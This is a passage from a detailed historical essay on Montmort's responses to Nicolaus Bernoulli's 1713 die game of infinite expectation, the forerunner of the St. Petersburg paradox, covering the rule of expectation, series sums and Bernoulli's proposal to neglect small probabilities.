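# Montmort's replies to Nicolaus Bernoulli's game of infinite expectation

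## The game, the two correspondents and the rule of expectation

In September 1713 the Basel mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent the French nobleman Pierre Rémond de Montmort a problem about a dice game. It is the ancestor of the St. Petersburg game, a standard puzzle about how much a gamble is worth. One player throws a die until a six appears, and the longer that takes, the more he wins. If the prize doubles with each throw, the ordinary rule for pricing a gamble gives this one an infinite price. Montmort first replied in November 1713, in a letter that he printed in a book. He wrote that the problem had no difficulty and came down to summing some series, and he did not mention infinity. In March 1714 he wrote in a private letter that he could not believe the player's advantage to be infinite, but he would not abandon the rule that makes it so. The replies differ because Nicolaus had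 meanwhile worked out the doubling case for him. In the first reply Montmort named only squares, cubes and "etc.", and he had probably not tried the doubling prizes. Both letters are in Bernoulli's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), an English translation by Richard Pulskamp.

### Montmort and Nicolaus Bernoulli

Montmort (1678–1719) was a rich man who did mathematics for pleasure. His father meant him for the law, but David (1962), in *De Montmort*, says he ran away to England, came home in 1699 after reading the philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, and soon after inherited a large fortune. He spent some years as a canon of Notre-Dame, bought the estate of Montmort in 1704, and gave up the canonry in 1706 to marry. He was no gambler, but friends had been pressing him to work out the banker's advantage at pharaon, a fashionable card game. Huron (1980),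 in *Un probabiliste disciple de Malebranche*, thinks Montmort might have published his results in learned journals rather than a book if Jakob Bernoulli of Basel had not died in 1705, leaving a long-awaited treatise on chance unfinished. Montmort wanted to make up for this loss to the public. His *Essay d'analyse sur les jeux de hazard*, an analysis of games of chance, came out in 1708, and a second edition more than twice as long followed in 1713.

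Nicolaus (1687–1759) was Jakob's nephew and had studied mathematics under him and under another uncle, Johann. According to Beeley's *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi*, he also trained as a lawyer because posts for mathematicians were scarce. In 1709 he took his doctorate with a dissertation on the uses of probability in law. His legal training is relevant here because he later insisted that the price of a gamble is a question of what one player justly owes another.

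The two came into contact through Johann, who lent his nephew the first edition of the *Essay* and in March 1710 sent Montmort Nicolaus's comments along with his own. Montmort and Nicolaus exchanged letters, and Nicolaus later stayed at Montmort's château for about three months, until the spring of 1713. Montmort told Johann that he could not work more than two hours at a stretch, while Nicolaus worked six without tiring. He recognised that Nicolaus was the stronger of the two, and wrote to him that August, "I am at present well behind you", in a letter translated in Bernoulli's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli with Montmort* (2009).

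Back in Basel, Nicolaus played a small part in the last stage of printing his uncle Jakob's treatise, the *Ars Conjectandi* ("art of conjecturing"). By Beeley's account, he corrected sheets already printed and added a short preface. He had hoped to complete the unfinished fourth part, but Jakob's son would let nobody see the papers. The letter in which Nicolaus set Montmort the die game opens with the news that the book has just left the press.

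### The rule of expectation

Both men priced gambles in the same way. Take each possible prize, multiply it by its probability, and add up the products. If the prizes are *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, the total is

*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + *p*₃*x*₃ + …

This total is the gamble's expectation, which also appears in the letters as the player's "lot" or "advantage". The rule of expectation is that the fair price of a gamble, the sum a player should pay so that neither side is favoured, equals its expectation. Nicolaus called the principle "our fundamental rule" and Montmort "our lemma".

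The rule of expectation began as an answer to the question of how two players should fairly divide the stakes if they break off a game before either has won. Dominique Baroux and Martine Bühler, in IREM de Paris' *Mnemosyne* (2021), trace the reasoning to Blaise Pascal, who took up the problem in 1654. Pascal held that the players gave up ownership of their money when they staked it, and received in exchange a right to wait for whatever chance might bring. A fair division must therefore leave each player indifferent between taking his share now and playing on. Suppose a player would have *A* by winning the next round and a smaller sum *B* by losing it. He is sure of *B* and has an even chance of the difference, so he should take *B* + (*A* − *B*)/2, which is halfway between the two sums.

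Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch mathematician, reached the same result by another route in 1657, in the first printed treatise on the subject. The text, in Dutch and French, is in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XIV. Probabilités* (1920). Someone hides 3 coins in one hand and 7 in the other and lets you choose a hand. Huygens held that the offer is worth exactly 5 coins, and he proved it by showing that a person with 5 coins can turn them into the very same gamble by playing a fair game:

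1. You stake your 5 coins against an opponent who also stakes 5, with equal chances of winning.
2. You agree that the winner, who collects all 10, will hand 3 back to the loser.
3. If you lose, you have 3. If you win, you have 10 − 3 = 7.

The side game is fair because it treats both players alike, and it gives you the same prospects as the original offer. Having 5 coins is therefore worth the same as having the gamble. In general, if *x* is the unknown value and the prizes are *a* and *b*, the winner keeps 2*x* − *a*. Setting this equal to *b* gives *x* = (*a* + *b*)/2.

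Huygens then extended the argument to unequal chances by adding players. Three chances of 13 coins and two chances of 8 are worth (3 × 13 + 2 × 8)/5 = 11. Jakob Bernoulli thought of a shorter proof, which IREM de Paris reproduces from the *Ars Conjectandi*. With Huygens's numbers, five players each take one of five boxes, three holding 13 coins each and two holding 8 each. Together they are certain to take all 55 coins. No player has better prospects than another, so each player's prospect is worth a fifth of the total, 11 coins.

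Neither proof depends on playing the game many times. Baroux and Bühler stress that Pascal and Huygens saw the formula as something to prove from the idea of a fair exchange, whereas modern textbooks often justify expectation as the average that a player's winnings approach in the long run. This helps to explain why Montmort and Nicolaus found the rule hard to give up, since doubting it meant doubting that equal treatment of the players determines the price.

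The proofs deal with a finite number of cases, so they do not cover the die game. Huygens's player must possess the sum *x* before he can stake it, and Jakob's players must be able to empty all the boxes. A game that may go on for ever has no last box, so the players could never empty them all. If its expectation is infinite, there is also no sum *x* that anyone could stake. Extending the rule to such a game requires a further argument.

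Montmort thought that the rule applied to decisions in life generally, not just to games. In his 1708 preface, available in English in Montmort's *Essay d'Analyse sur les Jeux de Hazard* (2019), he tells the reader to multiply what he hopes for by the probability of getting it, and to see whether the product equals or exceeds his stake, which might be money, pain or credit. In the same preface he scolds people who give up a small, certain good to pursue a greater one that is virtually impossible to get. These two pieces of advice conflict in the doubling game. By the rule, no price is too high to play, but the infinite value comes entirely from enormous prizes that the player will almost certainly never win.

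The correspondents also applied the rule to real money. In February 1711 Nicolaus examined a lottery in Lorraine whose organiser promised 25 livres back to anyone who bought fifty tickets and won nothing. He put the cost of that promise at about 184,000 livres. The organiser was keeping only 75,000, so he stood to lose about 109,000. Nicolaus was not surprised that a man who had run such a lottery went bankrupt.

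### Sums that settle and sums that do not

When a game has no last throw, its expectation is a sum with no last term. Some endless sums are perfectly well behaved. Take

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …

The running total goes 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16. Each new term halves the remaining gap to 1, so the total gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never passes it. A series whose running total settles on a finite number in this way is convergent, and that number is its sum.

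Nicolaus routinely handled geometric progressions, series in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. In January 1713, arguing about the proportion of boys and girls born in London, he used the fact that *s*/*q* + *s*/*q*² + *s*/*q*³ + … equals *s*/(*q* − 1), which gives 1 when *s* is 1 and *q* is 2. Montmort was less comfortable with them. David notes that Johann Bernoulli, in his comments on the first edition, found at least two places where Montmort had failed to write down the sum of a geometric progression.

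Now take

1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

After 20 terms the total is 10, after 2,000 terms it is 1,000, and it eventually passes every number. This is a divergent series, an endless sum whose running total does not settle on a finite number. In the expectation of a gamble, each term is a prize times its probability. The probabilities shrink as the game goes on, so the sum diverges only if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for it.

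### The fourth and fifth problems

Nicolaus's letter of 9 September 1713 contains five problems. The first three are about players who take coins from a common pot and pay coins into it. In the fourth, A promises B one coin if B throws a six with an ordinary die on the first throw, two coins if the first six comes on the second throw, three if it comes on the third, and so on. The problem is to find B's expectation. The fifth problem replaces the prizes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with one of four other progressions. Nicolaus gave only the opening terms, and the last two columns below continue them.

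| Problem | Prizes, throw by throw | Prize on the 10th throw | Prize on the 20th throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 … | 10 | 20 |
| Fifth, doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 512 | 524,288 |
| Fifth, tripling | 1, 3, 9, 27 … | 19,683 | 1,162,261,467 |
| Fifth, squares | 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 … | 100 | 400 |
| Fifth, cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64 … | 1,000 | 8,000 |

For the first six to come on throw *n*, B must miss *n* − 1 times and then succeed, which has probability (5/6)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/6. That is about 3 in 100 for the tenth throw and about 1 in 190 for the twentieth. Each extra throw multiplies the probability by 5/6. If the prize doubles or triples with each throw, the product of prize and probability keeps growing, so the expectation diverges. If the prizes are squares or cubes, the ratio of each prize to the previous one falls toward 1, so each product is eventually close to 5/6 of the one before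 and the series converge.

Nicolaus did not tell Montmort any of this. He said that the problems were mostly not difficult, but that Montmort would find "something most curious" in them. The hint covers all five problems and does not single out the doubling prizes.

Most readers who know the St. Petersburg game know it as a coin game. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in a letter to Nicolaus in May 1728, to simplify the case. In the coin game, B tosses until heads comes up and wins 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, 8 on the fourth and so on. The prize doubles with each toss and its probability halves, so every term of the expectation is 1/2, and the sum is the divergent series given above. With a die and the same prizes, the terms increase from 1/6 to 5/18 to 25/54 and so on, each five thirds of the one before.

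Both games have an infinite expectation, but the die game is the better bet. B's chance of winning 32 coins or more is 1 in 32 with the coin and about 2 in 5 with the die, since he only has to miss the six five times in a row. Cramer wrote that no person of good sense would give 20 coins for the coin game. That seems a reasonable guess, but it would be a poor one for the die game, which is the game Montmort was considering.

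### The printed letters and the Basel letters

Montmort printed his correspondence with the Bernoullis as the fifth part of the 1713 edition of his *Essay d'analyse sur les jeux de hazard*. A library record places the letters on pages 283 to 414. His first reply on the die game is in the last letter, dated 15 November 1713. Saurin, who read the book for the royal chancellor, had signed the official approval six days earlier. Montmort mentioned in the letter that the printers were working on the correspondence and had only three letters left to set, including this one.

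The 2009 English translation of Bernoulli garbles the fifth problem in the printed letters. It runs two progressions together as 1, 2, 4, 9, 16, 25 and omits the tripling prizes, so the case that caused the difficulty is missing. The 2013 translation has all four progressions.

The exchange continued after the book came out, although David (1962) thought it had apparently stopped. Bellhouse and Fillion (2015), in *Le Her and Other Problems in Probability*, count forty-two further letters between the two men in the university library at Basel. The first, of 25 January 1714, told Nicolaus that Montmort had sent him two copies of the new edition. Most of what they wrote about probability in these letters concerns other games, above all the card game Le Her. The passages on the die game were first printed in 1975, in the third volume of Jakob Bernoulli's collected works, the edition Pulskamp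 used for his 2013 translation. They are extracts from five letters written between February 1714 and December 1716. One of these is Montmort's second reply, of 24 March 1714, which is therefore not in the *Essay*.

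## Montmort's first reply, November 1713

Montmort answered two months later in a long letter from Paris dated 15 November 1713. He dealt with the die game in one sentence. "The two last of your five Problems have no difficulty", he wrote, as translated in Bernoulli. One only had to sum series whose numerators are squares, cubes "etc." and whose denominators form a geometric progression, and Nicolaus's late uncle Jakob had given the method. Montmort did not work out the sum for any of the prizes or mention that a sum might not exist.

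### The sums for each set of prizes

The *n*th term of the expectation is the *n*th prize times (1/6)(5/6)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the first six comes on throw *n*. With the prizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on of the fourth problem, the expectation is

1 × 1/6 + 2 × 5/36 + 3 × 25/216 + 4 × 125/1296 + …

This is not a geometric progression, because the ratio of each term to the one before keeps changing. Montmort did not say where Jakob had given his method, but Jakob had treated series of this kind in a dissertation of 1689. In his own preface Montmort passed on a report that Jakob's unfinished book would also contain new results on infinite series. The method is to split the series into geometric progressions, sum each of them, and add up the results. In the die game the pieces have a simple meaning if we imagine A paying out the prize one coin at a time:

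1. B gets a first coin whenever the six comes. That coin is worth 1/6 + 5/36 + 25/216 + …, which adds up to 1.
2. He gets a second coin only if he misses on the first throw. Its value is the same series without the first term, which leaves 5/6.
3. He gets a third coin only if he misses twice, so it is worth 25/36, and each further coin is worth 5/6 of the one before.

The values 1, 5/6, 25/36 and so on themselves form a geometric progression, and their sum is 1/(1 − 5/6) = 6. The fair price of the fourth game is therefore 6 coins.

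The same method works for the squares, with one more step. Since 4 = 1 + 3 and 9 = 1 + 3 + 5, B gets 1 coin for certain, 3 more if he misses once, 5 more if he misses twice, and so on. His expectation is 1 + 3(5/6) + 5(5/6)² + …, and splitting this series in the same way gives 66. For the cubes, the extra payments are 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on, and one further split gives 1,086.

The series for the doubling and tripling prizes don't need to be split, because they are already geometric. But each term is 5/3 times the previous one for the doubling prizes and 5/2 times for the tripling prizes, so neither series has a finite sum. The table gives the part of the expectation that comes from games ending within 10, 20 or 50 throws.

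| Prizes | Within 10 throws | Within 20 throws | Within 50 throws | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 … | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Squares | 19.8 | 47.6 | 65.7 | 66 |
| Cubes | 139 | 558 | 1,066 | 1,086 |
| Doubling | 41 | 6,838 | about 31 billion | none |
| Tripling | 1,060 | about 10 million | about 9 billion billion | none |

Montmort would not have seen the trouble with the doubling prizes from the first few terms. The running total of B's expectation is lower for these prizes than for the cubes until the fourteenth throw, and the sum for the cubes is finite. To see the trouble, he would have had to look at the ratio between terms or apply the usual formula for a geometric progression, which divides the first term by 1 minus the ratio. The formula gives (1/6)/(1 − 5/3) = −1/4 for the doubling prizes and −1/9 for the tripling prizes. B cannot lose anything once he has been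 let into the game, so a negative value makes no sense, and anyone who had got that far would have found a difficulty.

### How much Montmort got right

Montmort's description fits the squares and cubes exactly. The terms for the squares are one fifth of *n*²/(6/5)ⁿ, with squares in the numerators and a geometric progression in the denominators. If his "etc." stands for fourth and higher powers, he was right about those as well. Fourth powers give 23,826, and every higher power also gives a finite sum, because (5/6)ⁿ eventually shrinks faster than any fixed power of *n* grows. But his description doesn't cover prizes that double or triple, because their numerators also grow geometrically.

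One should not make too much of the omission by itself. The plain numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 of the fourth problem are not in his list either, and he could certainly sum that series. He had summed one of the same type in April 1711, in a letter to Nicolaus that appears in English in Montmort and Bernoulli's *On Waldegrave's Problem* (2009). The game there was a pool for three players, in which each newcomer adds a coin to the pot and the first player to win two games running takes it all. To find the third player's advantage, Montmort needed the sum of

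*m* + 2*m*² + 3*m*³ + 4*m*⁴ + …

Montmort split the series into geometric progressions, as above, and got *m*/(1 − *m*)². With *m* = 1/8, this led him to an advantage of 6/49 of a stake. With *m* = 5/6, the same formula gives 30, and a fifth of that is 6 coins, the answer to the fourth problem. So Montmort had the means to solve that problem more than two years before Nicolaus set it.

He was therefore right about three of the five sets of prizes, and Nicolaus had told him that most of the problems were not difficult. Montmort's experience also gave him little reason to expect a series with an infinite sum. The pot in the pool game grows by one coin at a time, while the chance of its lasting another round halves. Elsewhere in the 1713 edition, Montmort valued games in which players take turns in a changing pattern. Each player's lot in those games is a share of a fixed stake, so the series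 must converge to a value no greater than the stake. He warned that one such sum would be quite difficult to find, but he stressed setting up the series, writing that "all the skill consists in observing well the conditions of the game". It would have been natural for someone used to such games to think the die game finished once he had recognised the type of series.

### The rest of the letter

Most of the letter is about Le Her, a card game for two. According to Bellhouse and Fillion, the dealer, Pierre, gives Paul one card and himself another. Paul may make Pierre swap cards, unless Pierre has a king, and Pierre may then try to exchange his card for one from the deck. The higher card wins, and Pierre wins ties. Montmort and Nicolaus had been arguing for over a year about what Paul should do with a seven and what Pierre should do with an eight.

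Nicolaus thought Paul should change the seven. Montmort replied that the argument was circular. If Paul changes his seven, Pierre does best to change his eight. But if Pierre changes his eight, Paul does better to keep the seven. Pierre should then keep the eight, which means Paul should change the seven. "I hold the decision impossible", Montmort wrote in the letter, which is printed in full in Bernoulli. While he was writing, a letter arrived from his friend Waldegrave, an English gentleman who was overseeing the printing of the book. Waldegrave had found that if Paul decides by drawing a counter from a bag with three white ones for changing and five black ones for keeping, his chance is 2,831¾ in 5,525 whatever Pierre does, whereas a fixed rule can leave him with only 2,828. Montmort copied out Waldegrave's argument at length.

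He also offered Nicolaus a puzzle of the same kind. A father hides an odd or even number of chips in his hand. His son wins four coins for correctly guessing "even" and one coin for correctly guessing "odd". Montmort called the questions of how the father and son should each play very simple, but believed nobody could answer them.

Montmort turned to the five problems only after this. Following his sentence on the last two, he wrote that the third was much harder. He had worked on it with Waldegrave, and had taken a long time to satisfy himself that it gave Pierre neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. He would have liked a general solution but thought it beyond him, and he wrote that he was tired of searching and ready for "the gentle pleasure of doing nothing". This remark seems better explained by ordinary fatigue, since it comes directly after the third problem, which is well posed.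 Huron presents it instead as impatience with the endless disputes that badly posed problems cause. Montmort had not thought about the first two problems at all.

Montmort had reasons to be distracted. The Duchess of Angoulême, his wife's great-aunt, had died at his château in August. He was her executor, and he complained to Nicolaus that he had to spend all his time petitioning ministers. Huron connects this with two lawsuits over her will. Montmort was also in Paris, where by his own account he could never think properly. He did not write the letter for publication. He had doubted that either it or his previous one was worth printing, but Waldegrave wanted to include everything and Montmort let him.

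Fatigue can be only part of the explanation, however, because the same letter contains arithmetic that Montmort had done for amusement, and it took far more work than the doubling prizes would have. He wanted to know who gambles more, a man who stakes one gold coin on heads or tails every day for 31 days, or a man who stakes three gold coins on each of three days. He measured this by the expected size of each man's net gain or loss. For the first man he found 300,540,195/67,108,864, or about 4.48 coins, and for the second exactly 4½.

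### Whether page 402 had the doubling prizes

All this assumes that Nicolaus asked about doubling prizes. If he did not, Montmort's answer would be correct and complete. The doubt comes from the 2009 English translation, which gives the garbled progression 1, 2, 4, 9, 16, 25.

A copying slip would explain the error. The 2013 translation lists the doubling prizes first, then the tripling prizes, then the squares. A copyist who looked up after the 4 in the doubling prizes and resumed after the 4 in the squares would write exactly that sequence, omitting the rest of the doubling prizes and all of the tripling ones. The stray 2 makes sense only if the line once included a doubling progression.

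Later readers of the book found the doubling case in it. In his 1728 letter on the coin game, which has doubling prizes, Cramer gave his source as problem 5 on page 402. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin in St. Petersburg, wrote in November 1728 about the problems on pages 401 and 402 and discussed "the geometric progression 1, 2, 4, etc." Nicolaus could have described the problem to both men himself, so their accounts are not quite independent of him. Montmort's reply is better evidence, because when Nicolaus brought up the doubling prizes in February 1714 as an example from the fifth problem, Montmort did not object that he had never been asked about them. The slip is almost certainly in the 2009 translation, not the book.

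### Overlooked or dismissed

Montmort had seen the doubling prizes when he called the problem easy. Either he did not notice that the expectation is infinite, or he noticed and did not think it worth mentioning.

Montmort's skill with series is the main reason to suspect that he noticed the divergence. He had a general rule for summing figurate numbers (the triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, 10 and their relatives) raised to any power, and Huron reports that he was proud of it. Someone who could do that could see that a series diverges when each term is 5/3 of the one before. Nicolaus had also told him to expect something curious, and he had had two months to find it. But his rule deals with finite sums, where divergence doesn't arise, and he had missed things in infinite series before. In the pool game he worked out one series for three players and another for four, then gave up on larger numbers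 of players, admitting that he had "lacked courage". Nicolaus replied that he was astonished Montmort had not seen the pattern connecting the two series.

The rest of the letter also makes it hard to believe that Montmort saw the infinite value and didn't mention it. He spent pages on Le Her because calculation seemed to give no answer there, and he invented the game of the father and son to show the same thing. Near the end he described as "a true paradox" a bet on a run of piquet games that, by his reckoning, is favourable for 37 games, unfavourable for 39 and favourable again for 40. Someone so pleased with small oddities would surely have mentioned a game of infinite value. His reaction the following March, when Nicolaus had shown him the infinite value and he could not believe it, also suggests that it was new to him.

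Montmort probably overlooked the infinite expectation. He may well have recognised the doubling and tripling prizes as geometric progressions, which are easy to sum, and so not bothered to sum them. That would have been carelessness rather than a view on infinite expectations.

Histories of the problem tend to pass over the reply. Bellhouse and Fillion, whose subject is Le Her, mention that game and Waldegrave's help with the printing in their summary of the letter, but leave out the die game. Utah State University's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* goes straight from the publication of Montmort's book to Cramer's solution in its account of the problem's origin. Nicolaus answered Montmort in February 1714, agreeing that the two problems were not difficult but adding that Montmort "would have done well to seek the solution".

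## Nicolaus's objection and Montmort's second reply, 1714–1716

Nicolaus gave the solution himself in the same letter, written from Basel on 20 February 1714. He used an algebraic method rather than summing a series. Meusnier (2006), in *Nicolas, neveu exemplaire*, traces the method to Huygens. It works very well when a game repeats itself, as the die game does after every miss.

### The value −1/4

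Take the fourth problem, with prizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Let *x* be B's expectation before the first throw and *y* his expectation after he has missed once. One time in six he wins 1 coin at once, and five times in six he is left with *y*, so

*x* = (1 + 5*y*)/6.

After a miss, the prizes ahead of him are 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. Each is one coin more than the corresponding prize at the start, so *y* = *x* + 1. Putting this into the equation gives *x* = (5*x* + 6)/6, so *x* = 6.

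The method also works for the squares and cubes, though Nicolaus did not apply it to them. After a miss, the remaining square prizes are 4, 9, 16 and so on, which are 3, 5 and 7 coins more than 1, 4 and 9. Each increase is 1 more than twice the corresponding prize in the fourth problem, so the increases are worth 2 × 6 + 1 = 13 coins. Then *x* = (1 + 5(*x* + 13))/6, which gives 66. For the cubes, the increases are worth 217 coins and *x* is 1,086. Both answers agree with the series.

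With the doubling prizes, B has 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on ahead of him after a miss. That is exactly twice what he had at the start, so *y* = 2*x* and

*x* = (1 + 10*x*)/6.

This gives −4*x* = 1, so *x* = −1/4. Nicolaus called the result a contradiction.

He then suggested a way round it, which was to write the fraction as 1 divided by −4. The fractions 1/3, 1/2 and 1/1 grow as the denominator shrinks, and mathematicians of the time took 1/0 to be infinite. If the denominator keeps falling past zero to −4, one might suppose that the fraction keeps growing past infinity. B's expectation would then be "more than infinity", and Nicolaus said that the infinite series led to the same conclusion.

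Meusnier thinks Nicolaus faced two contradictions. A game with no losses had a negative value, and two accepted ways of computing an expectation disagreed, because the series gave an infinite sum. Nicolaus made the two methods agree by placing −1/4 beyond infinity, but this made the number both less and greater than zero. Meusnier regards this as an attempt to save the theory of expectation. Nicolaus doesn't seem to have been very attached to the idea, though. He wrote that "one might say" this, and he apologised for the phrase "more than infinity" when he repeated it. The rest of his argument requires only that the price be infinite.

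### Why the algebra fails

Nicolaus got from 6*x* = 1 + 10*x* to −4*x* = 1 by subtracting 10*x* from both sides, which is allowed only if *x* is finite. If *x* is infinite, both sides of the first equation are infinite and the subtraction has no meaning. The algebra proves only that if the game has a finite expectation, it is −1/4. Since the expectation cannot be negative, the game has no finite expectation.

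One can see what happens by stopping the game after a fixed number of throws, with B getting nothing if no six has come. With one throw allowed, the game is worth 1/6 of a coin. Allowing one more throw changes a value *v* into (1 + 10*v*)/6, by the same reasoning as before. The values for one, two, three and four throws are therefore

1/6, 4/9, 49/54, 136/81.

For *n* throws the value is (5/3)ⁿ/4 − 1/4, which exceeds a million coins by the thirtieth throw and grows without limit. Nicolaus's −1/4 is the second part of this formula. If the terms of the series shrank, the first part would approach zero as *n* increased, and the second part would be the correct sum. Here the first part grows instead, and the algebra that gives −1/4 leaves it out.

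Nicolaus did not put it this way. Meusnier warns against crediting him with the modern idea of a divergent series, which was developing only slowly. As late as 1748, Leonhard Euler was willing to use the formula 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) for any value of *r*. The same formula gives an expectation of −1/4 for the doubling prizes.

### A price at which B always loses

Nicolaus's main objection doesn't depend on the strange fraction. Suppose B pays A an infinite sum to play. B will eventually throw a six, and the prize is finite whichever throw it comes on, so B loses. He could avoid a finite prize only by never throwing a six, which Nicolaus called "morally impossible", meaning so improbable that a sensible person treats it as certain not to happen. The chance of throwing no six in a hundred throws is about 1 in 83 million, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of throws grows. Even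 if B missed for ever, he would never collect a prize.

This argument is strong because it assumes nothing about how much B values money or dislikes risk. Both correspondents understood a fair price as one that favours neither side, so a price that makes one side lose whatever happens cannot be fair.

But the argument works only against an infinite price. If B pays a million coins, he comes out ahead whenever he misses the first twenty throws, because the prize on the next one is 1,048,576 coins. The chance of that is about 1 in 38. If he pays a billion, the chance is still about 1 in 240. A defender of the rule of expectation could therefore say that no one should pay an infinite sum, and that the infinite expectation means only that every finite price is too low. That position is consistent, but it leaves the game without the fair price that the rule was supposed to supply.

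Nicolaus concluded that the just value of a gamble is not always the average of the prizes weighted by their chances, and he acknowledged that this was "against our fundamental rule". He argued that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when the prize is very great. This is the first proposal in the history of the game to discount small probabilities.

### Counting small probabilities as nothing

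The idea came from Nicolaus's uncle Jakob. Neugebauer (2010) explains in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* that Jakob called an event morally certain if its probability is so close to full certainty that nobody can perceive the difference. An event is morally impossible if its probability is only as large as the amount by which a morally certain event falls short of full certainty. Jakob wanted magistrates to fix the limit, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges would know when they had enough proof.

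Nicolaus had already used the idea in his law dissertation of 1709. He imagined a suspect facing ten pieces of evidence, each of which leaves innocence twice as probable as guilt. He multiplied 2/3 by itself ten times, got 1024/59049, or about 1 in 58, and inferred that the suspect was almost certainly guilty. Meusnier points out that the same calculation makes the probability of guilt 1/59049, which is about a thousand times smaller. On Jakob's principles, the suspect would be almost certainly innocent. Nicolaus had dismissed innocence because its probability was small, without comparing it with the probability of guilt.

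Neugebauer thinks Nicolaus devised the die game to find out what level of probability one may ignore. That is possible, given Nicolaus's background, but the letter that set the problem does not mention small probabilities. They first appear in February 1714, as an explanation of the infinite value.

In that letter Nicolaus did not say how small a probability has to be before it counts as nothing, and he attempted a figure only in 1728. The value of the game depends heavily on this threshold. Suppose we use Jakob's two levels. If we ignore every throw on which the first six has less than 1 chance in 100 of appearing, only the first 16 throws count, and the doubling game is worth about 886 coins. If we ignore only chances below 1 in 1,000, the first 29 throws count, and the game is worth about 680,000 coins.

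The value also depends on how one groups the cases. Each throw after the sixteenth has less than 1 chance in 100 of bringing the first six, but together these throws have about 1 chance in 18, which is not negligible. If we instead ignore late throws only once their combined chance falls below 1 in 100, we must count the first 26 throws, and the value rises from 886 coins to about 147,000. A judge can work with a rough limit because he only has to decide between two verdicts, but someone setting a price needs a number.

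Nicolaus applied his proposal consistently. If small probabilities count for nothing in the doubling game, the same should hold elsewhere, so he wondered whether even the value of 6 coins in the fourth problem might be too high. Jakob's two levels would reduce it to about 4.8 and 5.8 coins respectively.

He made a similar remark about lotteries. If a lottery has one or two very large prizes and very many tickets, he wrote, a single ticket is worth less than its equal share of the prize money. Many people wouldn't pay the full share. But suppose there are 100,000 tickets and one prize of 100,000 coins. If each ticket is worth less than 1 coin, all the tickets together are worth less than 100,000 coins, although their holders are certain to receive exactly that sum between them. Jakob's proof with the boxes rules this out, and it applies here because the number of cases is finite. Nicolaus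 had found a result in the doubling game that was hard to accept, but his remedy contradicts the rule in a case where the rule has a good proof.

### Montmort's reply

Montmort answered from Paris on 24 March 1714. By then, most of the excitement over Le Her had died down. Nicolaus had conceded the main point to Waldegrave and proposed peace. Montmort was pleased that they largely agreed, but Bellhouse and Fillion report that he put off explaining a remaining disagreement until another letter.

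Montmort's answer on the die game is only a few lines long. He renamed the players Pierre and Paul, with Paul throwing the die. He agreed that the fourth game is worth 6 coins, calling this "very true", and ignored Nicolaus's suspicion that 6 might be too high. He could not believe, however, that doubling prizes gave Paul an infinite advantage, or a more than infinite one as the fraction seemed to indicate. He thought the fraction "well found" but could not bring himself to "abandon our lemma, which must be generally true". He agreed that the matter deserved investigation and told Nicolaus that nobody was better able to do it.

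Montmort gave no reasons. He did not respond to the argument that a player who paid an infinite sum would always lose, and he said nothing about small probabilities or lottery tickets.

The lemma is probably the first proposition of his book, which has that heading. In the 1708 edition, Montmort stated it for two players and a fixed stake. If *m* chances win Pierre the whole stake and *n* chances win him nothing, his lot is *m*/(*m* + *n*) of the stake. The proof is that the two players' lots must add up to the stake and be in the same ratio as their chances. He wrote that he could have stated the lemma more generally with the same proof, but feared obscuring something "of the greatest evidence".

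The printed proof does not extend to the die game, because Pierre's promise has no upper limit and so there is no fixed stake for the players' lots to add up to. When Montmort wrote that the lemma "must be" generally true, he was stating a belief that went beyond his proof.

Montmort's definitions in the same book help to explain why he found an infinite advantage so hard to believe. Suppose Paul bets one écu, a silver coin, at even stakes that he will throw a double with two dice. He has 1 chance in 6, so Pierre's advantage is two thirds of an écu. If Paul has to make the bet three times, Montmort wrote, Pierre can count on two écus of profit, just as if Paul had given them to him as a present for playing three écus at heads or tails. Montmort treated an advantage as money in hand, even though Pierre might lose all three bets. By that standard, offering Paul the doubling game for nothing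 would mean giving him an infinite present.

### What the rule meant to him

The preface to the *Essay* shows how much Montmort expected of the rule. He criticised people who chase a good they can hardly hope to get, and also people who, out of mistrust, give up considerable and well-founded hopes to keep something worth far less. He blamed both mistakes on the belief that a blind power called Fortune distributes good and evil, and that rules of prudence are therefore useless.

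His remedy was the rule of expectation, because it lets a person tell a rash hope from a sound one. Following it is usually sensible. If a good of ordinary size is very improbable, its value multiplied by its probability is small, so nobody needs a separate principle for ignoring small probabilities.

The remedy fails in the doubling game because, under the rule, anyone who refuses to stake his whole fortune is too mistrustful. But if Montmort had given up the rule, he would have lost his way of telling rash hopes from sound ones. The preface shows that the rule mattered to him as more than a convenient formula. He did not mention the preface in his letter, though, so it doesn't prove that he had this in mind in March 1714.

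Montmort had admitted in the preface that the rule could not settle every question, because we often cannot tell what other people will do and because some problems involve more comparisons than the human mind can manage. He thought it impossible, for instance, to determine whether a bishop or a knight is worth more in chess. Neither difficulty arises in the die game, so it was the kind of problem he believed mathematics could settle. Nobody makes a choice after the price has been agreed, and the calculation is short.

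Montmort's preface suggests that he was interested in applying probability to practical matters, although Neugebauer, following the mathematician Sandor Csörgö, says he was not. Montmort wrote that he had left out a part on political, economic and moral questions because he lacked established facts to work from, and he praised the astronomer Edmond Halley for calculating the price of life annuities from records of deaths.

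### Why both beliefs cannot stand

The argument that Paul's advantage is infinite assumes that the lemma is true of every game, that Pierre will pay every prize he has promised, and that the infinite series of each prize times its probability has a sum. That sum would be greater than any finite number. Montmort accepted the lemma but rejected the conclusion, so he had to give up one of the other two assumptions.

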